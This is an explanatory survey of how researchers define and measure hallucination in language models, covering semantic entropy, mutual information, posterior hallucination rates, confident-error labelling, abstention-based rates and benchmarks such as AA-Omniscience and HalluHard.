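Frequency can also cause errors in the opposite direction, when a common association overrides a detail in the question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants to go to a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk such short distances, but the car has to be there to be washed.

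Hu and colleagues describe this as a competition between two patterns, one that fits the question and a more common one that does not. Under their assumptions, the ratio of the wrong answer's probability to the right answer's is at least roughly the ratio of the two patterns' frequencies in the training data. If the misleading pattern is ten times as common, the wrong answer is at least about ten times as probable. However, the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt does not change the relative weight of the two patterns, which is most of what needs to be proved. A model that gave proper weight to the words "car wash" would not satisfy this assumption.

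Their experiments measure errors but not frequencies in the training data. In 500 everyday questions built around tempting associations, Gemini chose the wrong action in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek in 36.4%. In a separate set of 2,925 questions, models had to choose between two similar scientists, given a description that fitted both except for one decisive fact. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%, depending on the model and its settings. Many of the errors remained even when the model could answer separate questions about the relevant facts. In these cases the model had the knowledge but failed to use it, and counting how often those facts appear in the training data would not reveal that failure.

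Hu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a prompt that asks which physicist, Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi, did not formulate special relativity. A model may answer "Albert Einstein" because his name often appears with the theory. A program that flagged answers rarely associated with special relativity in the training data would approve Einstein and flag Fermi, the correct answer.

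## Definitions by the model's uncertainty

Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same question ten times and check whether the answers agree, whereas outsiders can rarely count the facts in its training data. If the answers disagree, the model probably lacks the knowledge to answer. This test appeals to researchers who want a definition in code, because a program can measure disagreement without an answer key or a human reader, even for questions that nobody knows how to answer.

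### Words, meanings and missing knowledge

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If outcome $i$ has probability $p_i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

The unit is the nat. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely.

The entropy depends on what counts as an outcome. Asked for the capital of France, a model might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If every string of words is a separate outcome, the entropy is high even though the model always names the same city. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by computing entropy over meanings.

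A model's answers can also differ in meaning for more than one reason. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) shows this with two medical questions. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin, so a model whose answers vary is missing some knowledge, which statisticians call epistemic uncertainty. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several plausible answers, including metformin and sulfonylureas, so even a well-informed model may name different drugs. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the question itself and does not suggest that any of the answers is false.

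### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues compute semantic entropy in four steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the question. They set the temperature, which controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens, to 1 so that the answers can vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a language model makes this decision. The program compares each new answer with the first one in every existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.
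3. Estimate the probability of each group by adding up the probabilities of its answers and rescaling the totals to sum to 1. If the model's probabilities are not available, use the share of the ten answers that fall in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Suppose a model answers a question about the year a bridge opened. Seven answers say 1912, two say 1913 and one says 1921. Using the shares as probabilities, the semantic entropy is

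$$-(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.80 \text{ nats}$$

The entropy of ten answers is highest when all ten differ in meaning, at $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. If the bridge opened in 1912 but all ten answers give 1913, they form one group with probability 1, so the entropy is 0, the same as if all ten had been right.

Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for each answer. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right mutation of a protein (G12C) and sometimes a wrong one (G12D), and both answers have the same semantic entropy.

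Farquhar and colleagues use high entropy to detect what they call confabulations, not to define hallucination. Confabulations are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. The term excludes misconceptions that a model has learned from its training data, lies told in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning. Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for nearly the opposite, a confident error that no tested rephrasing of the question corrects.

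Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five collections of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and simple mathematics. They withheld the passages that accompany some of these questions, because the models made too few errors to study when given them. GPT-4 then compared each answer with a reference answer. The average AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for ordinary entropy over wording. It was 0.698 for P(True), a method that asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score.

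They also adapted semantic entropy to biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people. A program split each biography into claims, generated questions that each claim might answer, and measured how consistently GPT-4 answered them. The method again separated true from false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether they were true, but the test covered only 150 claims, 45 of them false.

Farquhar and colleagues describe their results on sentence-length answers as a lower bound on how well semantic entropy detects confabulations, because the errors they scored also included consistent ones, which the method cannot catch. This is plausible but hard to check, because a direct test would need separate labels for arbitrary errors. The obvious way to get those labels is to sample answers repeatedly, which the detector already does.

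The signal seems to be weaker in some later models. *DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) compared several scores based on agreement between samples. On trivia questions, the best score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama-3-8B, but only about 0.65 for the larger GPT-4o and for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Questions with several right answers

Tomov and colleagues explain mathematically why semantic entropy works on trivia questions. They measure missing knowledge by how far the model's distribution of answers, $p$, is from the true one, $p^*$:

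$$\text{KL}(p^* \parallel p) = \sum_i p^*_i \ln \frac{p^*_i}{p_i}$$

If only one answer is right, this reduces to $-\ln p(\text{right answer})$. In the bridge example, no year has a probability above 0.7, so the missing knowledge is at least $-\ln 0.7$, or about 0.36, whichever year is right. High entropy therefore guarantees missing knowledge. Low entropy makes missing knowledge unlikely only if the model is accurate on average, because such a model cannot often be confident and wrong.

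These guarantees fail when a question has several right answers. Suppose a model names three diabetes drugs with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the true distribution is the same, the model is missing no knowledge. If only the third drug is right, the missing knowledge is $-\ln 0.1$, or about 2.30. The entropy of the model's answers is 0.80 in both cases. Tomov and colleagues prove that no score based on the answer distribution alone can distinguish such cases. When they tested existing methods on questions with several right answers, performance fell to nearly random.

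*Why Don't You Know?* (2026) measured the effect with 539 sets of three related questions. One question in each set had a single right answer, one had several, and one was too vague to answer without clarification. The study scored 16 methods by how well they ranked answers from five models, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy scored 0.589 on the questions with one answer and 0.429 on those with several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." If a model divides its probability equally among $N$ right answers, its entropy is $\ln N$ even though every answer it gives is right.

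Vague questions caused the opposite error. Models almost never asked for clarification. Instead, they settled on one interpretation and answered consistently, so their uncertainty was lower than for ordinary wrong answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.444 on a test that mixed these questions with the single-answer ones.

One remedy is to tell the program which questions are ambiguous. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found that this information helps predict errors from uncertainty. But its models learn to recognise ambiguity from labelled examples, so somebody must first judge which questions are ambiguous.

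### Mutual information between successive answers

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues (2024) try to isolate missing knowledge by collecting more information than the answer distribution contains. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) counts theirs among the few theoretically grounded attempts to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, in a field that relies mostly on heuristics. According to Sharma and David (2025), in *Assessing Correctness in LLM-Based Code Generation via Uncertainty Estimation*, the method asks a question, adds the model's answer to the prompt and asks again. If the second answer depends strongly on the first, the model probably doesn't know the truth. Mutual information measures this dependence:

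$$I(Y_1;Y_2) = \sum_{y_1,y_2} p(y_1,y_2)\,\ln\frac{p(y_1,y_2)}{p(y_1)\,p(y_2)}$$

Here $p(y_1,y_2)$ is the probability that the model answers $y_1$ and then $y_2$. If the first answer does not influence the second, the mutual information is 0.

Suppose one model, asked to name a princess in the film *Frozen*, answers "Elsa" 67% of the time and "Anna" 33% of the time, whatever answer is already in the prompt. Another model, asked for a poet's birthplace, picks one of two towns at random, then repeats whichever town it sees in the prompt. The semantic entropy is similar in the two cases, at 0.63 and 0.69. The mutual information is 0 for the princesses and 0.69 for the towns, so it correctly identifies the model that is guessing.

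This works only if dependence between answers is a sign of ignorance, but right answers can also depend on each other. A model might name Anna because Elsa is already in the prompt, and Elsa because Anna is. If its first answer is equally likely to be either name and its second is always the other one, the mutual information is again 0.69, although both answers are right. A model that gives the same wrong answer whatever is in the prompt scores 0.

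Sharma and David later tested semantic entropy and this method on computer programs written by language models. Code seems a favourable case because equivalence is much clearer for programs than for sentences. Two programs are equivalent if they behave identically on every possible input. No algorithm can decide this for all programs, so Sharma and David checked only up to a certain depth. The paper's abstract reports a "strong correlation" between uncertainty and correctness, but its list of contributions describes the correlation as weak and negative. If uncertain programs tend to be wrong, the correlation should be negative, but a weak one would be poor support for using either score to define an error.

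### The posterior hallucination rate

*Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI* (Jesson, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) goes further and defines hallucination itself by probability. It studies prompts that give several solved examples and then a new question. One prompt shows news stories with labels such as "Sports" and "Science", then asks for the label of a story about British canoeists. Llama-2-7B answered "Sports" 18 times out of 24 and gave other answers, such as "Olympics", six times, so the paper puts the hallucination rate at 25%. "Olympics" may describe the story well, but it is not one of the task's labels.

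They assume that a hidden rule $f$ produced the examples and assigns a probability to every possible answer. An answer $y$ to question $x$ is a hallucination if it is too improbable under that rule:

$$\ln p(y \mid x, f) < Q_\epsilon(f,x)$$

The cut-off $Q_\epsilon$ is the $\epsilon$-quantile of the log-probabilities of answers drawn from the rule. Suppose the rule gives three answers probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, none counts as a hallucination, because even the rarest makes up more than 5% of the rule's answers. With $\epsilon = 0.75$, all but the most probable answer count as hallucinations.

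Nobody can observe the rule, so the posterior hallucination rate averages over all the rules that might have produced the examples $D$ in the prompt:

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \iint \mathbf{1}\{\ln p(y \mid x,f) < Q_\epsilon(f,x)\}\; dP(y \mid x,D)\; dP(f \mid D)$$

A program can estimate this rate without a reference answer. It has the model continue the list with invented examples and treats the longer list as a stand-in for the rule. It samples answers using the longer list to find the cut-off, then samples answers using the original prompt and counts how many fall below it. It repeats this with other invented lists and averages the results. The rate therefore measures how well the model's answers fit those it would give after inventing more examples.

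The method relies on two strong assumptions. It assumes that a hidden rule of this kind exists, which implies that the order of the examples does not matter. It also assumes that the model's predictions match those of an ideal statistician who starts with the right beliefs about possible tasks and updates them by Bayes' theorem.

Jesson and colleagues first tested the method on artificial numerical tasks whose rule they knew. The estimate followed the true rate closely when the prompt contained few examples, but was too low when it contained many. They then tried six language tasks, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.75 to compare the estimate with the share of wrong answers. The two matched well on three tasks, including news classification. On the other three, including one about medical questions, the estimate was inaccurate and Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing. This is a serious weakness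 because developers most need a warning when the model cannot do the task.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024), published in the same month, tested the assumption about Bayesian updating directly. For example, if a model is given results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and invents results for some of the others, its prediction for the next patient should stay the same on average, because invented patients provide no new evidence. In experiments with models including Llama 2 and GPT-4, this held for short invented sequences, but predictions drifted in longer ones. Jesson and colleagues call these tests stringent and argue that their own approach is still useful in practice. The drift may have mattered less in their language experiments, which used only five invented examples at a time.

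### Definition or detector

If a laboratory defines hallucination as high uncertainty, the correct answer about sotorasib counts as a hallucination because the model sometimes gives a different one, while ten identical wrong dates for the bridge do not. A better formula cannot fix this, because truth can change while the model stays the same. For example, the claim that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo became false in 2024, but any score computed only from a model trained before then stayed the same, including semantic entropy, mutual information and the posterior hallucination rate.

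The laboratory could also easily game the definition by setting the temperature to 0. The model would then choose its most probable token at every step, so all ten answers should be identical and the semantic entropy of every question should be 0. The laboratory could report that it had eliminated hallucination without correcting any errors.

Ordinary training can have a similar effect. *The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) compared the base version of Qwen3-14B with the version trained to follow instructions. All ten answers fell into a single group for 1.0% of questions with the base model and 28.5% with the trained one. The effect was much smaller in some other model families. When all the answers fall into one group, semantic entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong.

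The laboratory could instead keep truth as its definition and use uncertainty as a detector, but it would then need truth labels to measure how often the detector is right. Farquhar and colleagues' figure of 0.790, for example, depends on GPT-4's labels. The result also depends on the choice of questions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA's questions about misconceptions and got only 0.58. Average entropy was 0.060 for correct answers and 0.115 for incorrect ones. The paper concludes that semantic entropy detects "uncertainty, not incorrectness".

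Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, extend this objection to most uncertainty methods for language models. They compare these methods to clustering, which groups similar items without identifying what the groups represent. They are right that answers can agree without being true, but calling the methods "fundamentally blind to factual reality" goes too far. On questions with one right answer, a reasonably accurate model tends to answer consistently when it is right, which is why the detectors have some success.

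Farquhar and colleagues accept that their method does not guarantee factuality, but argue in effect that a narrower concept is still useful. When its uncertainty is high, a chatbot can decline to answer, warn the user or search for more information. Unstable answers are also a fault in themselves. A doctor who gets a different drug target each time they ask has good reason to look it up, even if the latest answer is right. Separating unstable answers from learned misconceptions also makes sense, because sampling more answers will not expose a misconception.

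Farquhar and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary. A program can estimate arbitrariness from the model alone, by measuring how unstable its answers are, but it needs a reference to establish that an answer is wrong. Uncertainty can therefore only partly define confabulation, even though it is a narrower concept than hallucination.

### Choices that remain

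Measuring instability also requires judgement, for example about whether two answers mean the same thing. A model asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The program put these answers in separate groups, so it wrongly predicted a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the difference was probably irrelevant and that grouping depends on context and judgement.

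For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser rule, under which two answers match if at least one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. This would group "1998" with "1 October 1998", but "1998" also matches "5 May 1998", which contradicts "1 October 1998". If the program compares each new answer only with the first in each group, the three answers form one group when "1998" comes first, with an entropy of 0, and two groups when "1 October 1998" comes first, with an entropy of 0.64. The researchers also chose their entailment models partly by how well the models helped to predict errors, so truth labels influenced the measure before the final test.

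Estimating the probabilities involves choices too. Sharma and David describe three incorrect programs that behave differently, and assign them probabilities of 0.9995, 0.0004 and 0.0001. The standard formula gives an entropy of about 0.005, which suggests near certainty. The formula printed in their paper leaves out the weights $p_i$ and gives about 17. They also tried treating the three programs as equally likely, which gives 1.10.

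The sampling settings also affect the label. If a model gives a different answer 10% of the time, ten samples will miss it with probability $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so two runs can easily produce different labels. Farquhar and colleagues report that their method is not particularly sensitive to how they sample. But Liu found that the share of TruthfulQA questions with only one group of answers fell from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. Changing the grouping method had a larger effect. The share was 40% when a program grouped answers by overlapping pairs of words, and 79% when it compared embeddings.

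Finally, someone has to decide how much entropy is too much. The bridge question scored 0.80 on a scale from 0 to 2.30, and the formula doesn't determine whether that is high. Chauhan sorts errors into four types by whether the samples agree and whether the model gives its tokens high probability. Chauhan sets the threshold for each measure at the value that best separates correct from incorrect answers, so the categories depend on truth labels even though the scores do not.

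Changing the measure of uncertainty can affect the result more than changing any of these settings. Chen and colleagues had Qwen2.5-32B answer a set of science questions, then made two lists of the 10% with the highest uncertainty, one using semantic entropy and the other using P(True). The Jaccard similarity of the lists (the number of questions on both divided by the number on at least one) was 0.080, so they shared about 15% of their questions, compared with about 10% for two random lists.

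## Hallucination as confident error

A model that gives the same wrong date ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, so a definition based on uncertainty will miss the error. Kim and colleagues propose combining truth with confidence. They define a hallucination as a confidently incorrect response, and call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty:

$$h(y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ is wrong and expresses no doubt, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

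A hallucination can be defined as an error that a model states confidently. If a bridge opened in 1912, "It opened in 1913" is a hallucination, but "I'm not sure, maybe 1913" is not. Kim and colleagues give two reasons for this definition. Current models are so fluent that nearly all their output is plausible, so plausibility no longer distinguishes hallucinations from other output. Confident errors are also more dangerous, because readers get no hint that they should check the answer.

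Confidence here depends on an answer's wording, which a program can read, but the program still has to recognise doubt. "I don't know" is easy to classify, while "most guidebooks give 1913" could be a hedge or a report of strong evidence. In a footnote, Kim and colleagues count low-confidence answers such as "I am not sure but maybe" as expressed uncertainty, but their formal definitions require a refusal or a stated confidence score of 0, so an answer with a stated confidence of 5% would count as confident. This inconsistency probably affected few of their labels, because the models they tested usually gave high scores to their wrong answers and scores near zero when they declined to answer.

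### An audit of 91 papers

Kim and colleagues collected the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of the 91 papers, 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, 21% as output unfaithful to a source, and 4% as output that contradicts itself. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four said that their own work did so.

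The 24 authors may not be typical, since people with strong views on definitions are more likely to answer a survey about them. Some of the classifications are also debatable. Kim and colleagues list Bang and colleagues' HalluLens under "any factual error", although it explicitly excludes errors that match the training data, such as the outdated answer about the Tokyo Olympics. Kim and colleagues also list Jesson and colleagues' paper under "confident error", although its definition depends on how improbable an answer is under a hidden rule, not on how confidently the model states it. Reclassifying a few papers would change the percentages slightly, but the field would still be divided.

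### Labelling a question by its paraphrases

Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations into two types, according to whether the model can answer the same question when someone asks it differently. Their rule works as follows:

1. Ask the model the original question. If the answer is right, there is no hallucination.
2. If not, ask again using paraphrases that add no hints, different instructions (such as "Return a concise answer only") and different sampling settings.
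3. If any of the responses is right, label the question a semantic illusion.
4. If none is right but at least one expresses uncertainty, label it expressed uncertainty.
5. If all are wrong and none expresses uncertainty, label it a confabulation.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, but expressed uncertainty does not. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. Kim and colleagues expect a change of prompt to correct many semantic illusions, because the model evidently has the knowledge. Correcting a confabulation, in their sense, probably requires outside information or retraining.

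The invented example below applies the rule to four models. The bridge opened in 1912.

| Prompt | Model A | Model B | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year did the bridge open?" (original) | 1913 | 1913 | 1913 | I don't know |
| "When did the bridge open?" | 1913 | 1921 | 1913 | I don't know |
| "What was the bridge's opening year?" | 1912 | 1908 | I don't know | 1912 |
| Label | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty | Semantic illusion |

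The labels for models C and D conflict with the definition. Model C gave the user a confident wrong answer, but the rule does not count this as a hallucination because the model expressed doubt when given a paraphrase the user never entered. Model D never gave a wrong answer, yet the rule counts its first "I don't know" as a hallucination. This happens because the definition applies to one response, while the rule applies to a whole question. A program could avoid the conflict by first checking whether the original response was wrong and confident, then using the paraphrases only to sort the responses that were both.

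Model B also confabulates under Farquhar and colleagues' definition, because its wrong answers vary arbitrarily. A model that answered "1913" every time would confabulate only under Kim and colleagues' definition.

### Stable labels and lucky guesses

Kim and colleagues applied the rule to trivia and other short factual questions, using Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question with the help of AI. About ten paraphrases were enough to reproduce the labels from all 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. The labels changed less than the wording of the answers. Across repeated conditions, Llama produced identical text 34% of the time, but its labels agreed 85% of the time.

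This shows that the labels are fairly reliable, but not that they are valid. The rule needs an answer key, so it cannot label answers to unsettled questions. The labels also depend on which prompts the researchers try. Another paraphrase can change a label from confabulation to semantic illusion, but never the reverse, because an earlier right answer still counts. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the labels as diagnostics, not as properties of the model. They treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how much knowledge the model cannot access. However, the model never correctly answered the questions labelled as expressed uncertainty either, so the limit should include them.

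A lucky guess also counts as knowledge, since one right answer is enough for a semantic illusion. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma was right on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four out of 30. Suppose a model knows only that a bridge opened in one of ten years and picks one at random each time. The chance that it is right at least once in ten attempts is

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

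With 30 attempts, the chance is 96%. Real answers to similar prompts are not independent, so luck probably matters less than this. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases do not make the right answer more probable on average. This is good evidence that the paraphrases do not hint at the answer, but it does not rule out luck. Requiring right answers to most of the paraphrases would reduce the problem, but the typical semantic illusion would then no longer count as knowledge.

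### Inviting the model to express doubt

The results depend heavily on one instruction. Kim and colleagues labelled the questions twice, first with three instructions that asked only for an answer, and then with a fourth added that included "If uncertain, say: I don't know." The table shows how the labels were distributed among questions the models did not answer correctly.

| Label | Three instructions | With the "I don't know" instruction |
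|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% |
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% |

They then tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. On average, the seven detectors based on uncertainty missed 34% of the confabulations under the first scheme and 50% of those that remained under the second. The miss rate varied widely between methods, with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points. The higher rate under the second scheme is expected because the remaining confabulations are errors for which the model never expressed doubt, even when invited to. Detectors that read the model's internal states did better on confabulations than those that relied on its wording.

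Correcting confabulations was harder still. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. These results support the distinction between the two types, since the methods used only the original prompts, not the paraphrases on which the labels were based.

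Kim and colleagues conclude from existing detectors' scores that the detectors mostly measure expressed uncertainty. Under the second scheme, the uncertainty-based detectors gave questions labeled "expressed uncertainty" an average hallucination score of 0.57, compared with 0.42 for both confabulations and semantic illusions. But the extra instruction did not change the response to the original prompt, which was the detectors' only input. Most of the questions that moved to "expressed uncertainty" must therefore have originally received a confident wrong answer, as with model C. Flagging such an answer was correct by Kim and colleagues' own definition, but they count it as a failure. The detectors also gave expressed uncertainty the highest scores under the first scheme, where this problem is smaller, but only 2% of the questions had that label.

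### Certainty and knowledge

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, also ask whether a model has the knowledge it needs, but they measure certainty from the model's probabilities or similar scores instead of its wording. Their grid has four types of wrong answer:

| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| The model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

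Their test for knowledge requires more than one right answer. A model has the knowledge if it consistently answers direct prompts correctly, and lacks it if it consistently fails. They then look for other prompts with the same meaning that make a model with the knowledge answer wrongly. Model A, which was right once in three attempts, would not clearly meet either condition. Requiring consistency makes lucky guesses less of a problem but leaves some errors outside the grid.

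To check the test, Simhi and colleagues used steering, which changes a model's internal activations while it runs. They reasoned that steering can only bring out knowledge the model already has. Steering reduced errors by up to 22% where the model had passed the knowledge test, and by less than 8% where it had failed. The difference supports their test, although steering may also produce some right answers by chance.

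They found certainty misalignment in 9% to 43% of cases, using three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. A detector based on certainty misses these errors and uninformed guesses, but it can detect hesitation and informed hedging. The name "informed hedging" is misleading, because the answer need not contain a hedge. A model may write "1913" with no sign of doubt while giving it a low probability, and Kim and colleagues would call that answer confident. Simhi and colleagues also count any answer that differs from the answer key as a hallucination, so their grid has the same difficulty with "221B Baker St." as any exact comparison.

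### Consistency and confidence

DECK, Chauhan's grid of sample agreement and token probability, leaves out knowledge and is meant to show which detectors could catch an error. Chauhan uses "confabulation" for errors that vary across samples and have low token probability, which is closer to how Farquhar and colleagues use the word than to how Kim and colleagues use it. The last three columns show which detectors should catch each type.

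| Type of error | Samples agree? | Token probability | Consistency check | Probability check | Separate model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | High | Yes | No | Yes |
| Entrenched | Yes | High | No | No | Yes, unless it shares the error |
| Confabulation | No | Low | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Knotted | Yes | Low | No | Yes | Yes |

Combining a consistency check with a probability check would therefore cover everything except entrenched errors. A program needs a source of knowledge beyond the model's behaviour to detect those. A judge model provides one, but it will accept the error if it learned the same misconception from similar training data.

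Chauhan tested these predictions on Llama-3-8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The hardest test used 500 questions that have no known answer. The models should have declined to answer, but they confidently fabricated answers 88% to 93% of the time. All three kinds of detector performed close to chance or worse. For GPT-4o, 13 of the 15 scores had an AUROC below 0.5. Chauhan attributes this to models repeating the same fabrication with high probability, while the judges lack the information to correct it.

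The evidence for repetition is weaker than the percentages suggest, because only Llama's result tests whether the fabrications recur. In the grid, 62% of Llama's answers, 72% of GPT-4o's and 71% of Gemini's are in the entrenched type. But for GPT-4o and Gemini, the program measured consistency by exact match, so every answer scored 0, and the threshold classed them all as "consistent". Another 27% of Llama's answers were in the drift type, where samples differ.

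The three groups of researchers use different evidence for confidence, so they can classify the same answer differently. If a model answers "1913" every time without hedging but gives it a low probability, Kim and colleagues would classify the error as confident, Simhi and colleagues as low in certainty, and Chauhan as knotted.

### How abstentions change a hallucination rate

Once expressed uncertainty no longer counts as hallucination, researchers have to decide what to do with abstentions when they calculate a rate. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines to answer the other 30. There are three reasonable ways to calculate its hallucination rate:

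| Divide the wrong answers by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10/100 | 10% |
| Questions the model answered | 10/70 | 14% |
| Questions it did not answer correctly | 10/40 | 25% |

The first rate estimates how often a user will get a wrong answer. The second estimates how much to distrust an answer when the model gives one. The third estimates how often the model makes something up when it doesn't give the right answer.

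The rates can also move in different directions. Suppose developers teach the model the answers to 20 of the 30 questions it declined. It now has 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 10 abstentions. The first rate stays at 10% and the second falls to 11%, but the third doubles to 50%, even though the model gives more right answers and no more wrong ones.

Models' abstention rates differ enough to affect real comparisons. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the time and o4-mini 1%.

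### AA-Omniscience

The third calculation is the basis of a widely used measure from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced the test partly because most benchmarks reward guessing over abstention. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula as

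$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

The company also publishes accuracy and a net score, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts a point for a wrong one and ignores abstentions. Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest setting, leads on both, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. If the net score also ignores partial answers, the model answered about 12% of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower. The model with the best net score therefore gives a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right.

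Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by another Gemini 4 model. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is third at 8%. In an earlier version of the ranking, Artificial Analysis listed another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, as the lowest, at 1%. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would have a rate of 0%, and very small models presumably do well because they decline most questions.

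These figures are easy to misread. The 4.2% in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, although the article reports that the model hallucinates "4.2% of the time". The article also implies that the model answered at least 45% of the questions correctly, so wrong answers made up at most 0.55 × 4.2%, or about 2.3%, of the total.

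Artificial Analysis reduces the incentive to decline everything by also rewarding accuracy. Its overall ranking of models gives accuracy on this test a weight of 10% and 1 minus the hallucination rate a weight of 5%, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The model that learned 20 more answers would gain 2 points for accuracy and lose 1.25 for its higher hallucination rate, so its overall score would still rise.

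### HalluHard

Counting claims instead of questions creates another choice of denominator. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, test models in conversations of three turns about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Except in programming, the models must cite sources for their factual claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if the cited source does not exist or does not support it, so a true claim with an invented citation is a hallucination. The rate is

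$$H = \frac{\text{hallucinated claims}}{\text{extracted and verifiable claims}}$$

If a model declines to answer, there are no claims to extract, so the abstention isn't counted. This is like dividing by the number of questions answered, except that a response with five claims counts five times as much as a response with one. To limit this effect, Fan and colleagues sample at most five claims from each response.

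In their results for Claude Opus 4.5 on legal questions, the hallucination rate was slightly lower with high reasoning effort, but the user received more false or unsupported claims. With low effort, 46.2% of the 1,184 claims they checked were hallucinated, or about 547. With high effort, the rate fell to 44.8%, but there were 1,454 claims, so the number of hallucinated claims rose to about 651.

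For programming, Fan and colleagues count whole responses rather than individual claims, because checking a function in isolation doesn't show whether the model defined it elsewhere in the code. A response counts as a hallucination if it contains even one invented function. Refusals count toward the total number of responses, so they can lower the rate. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had an average hallucination rate of 30.2%, but this figure combines three per-claim rates with one per-response rate.

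The choice of questions affects abstention too. In a separate experiment with 350 short questions, Fan and colleagues asked models about invented artworks and research papers, and about real but obscure ones. The models declined more often when the items were invented and hallucinated more often when they were obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that obscure items leave some trace in the training data, which makes the models more likely to guess. A laboratory could therefore get a lower hallucination rate from the same model by testing it mainly on invented items.

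### Scoring with a confidence threshold

Rates describe what a model did, while a scoring rule can also influence whether it answers. If only right answers earn points, a model should always guess, because a guess might be right and an abstention never is. In *Why language models hallucinate*, Kalai, Vempala and two colleagues propose to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to penalise errors accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, its expected score for answering is

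$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, for example, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right.

The table compares two models. The first gives 60 right answers and 10 wrong ones, and abstains on 30 questions. The second guesses on those 30 questions instead and gets five right, for a total of 65 right answers and 35 wrong ones.

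| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | Model that abstains | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 60 | 65 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 50 | 30 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 30 | −40 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −30 | −250 |

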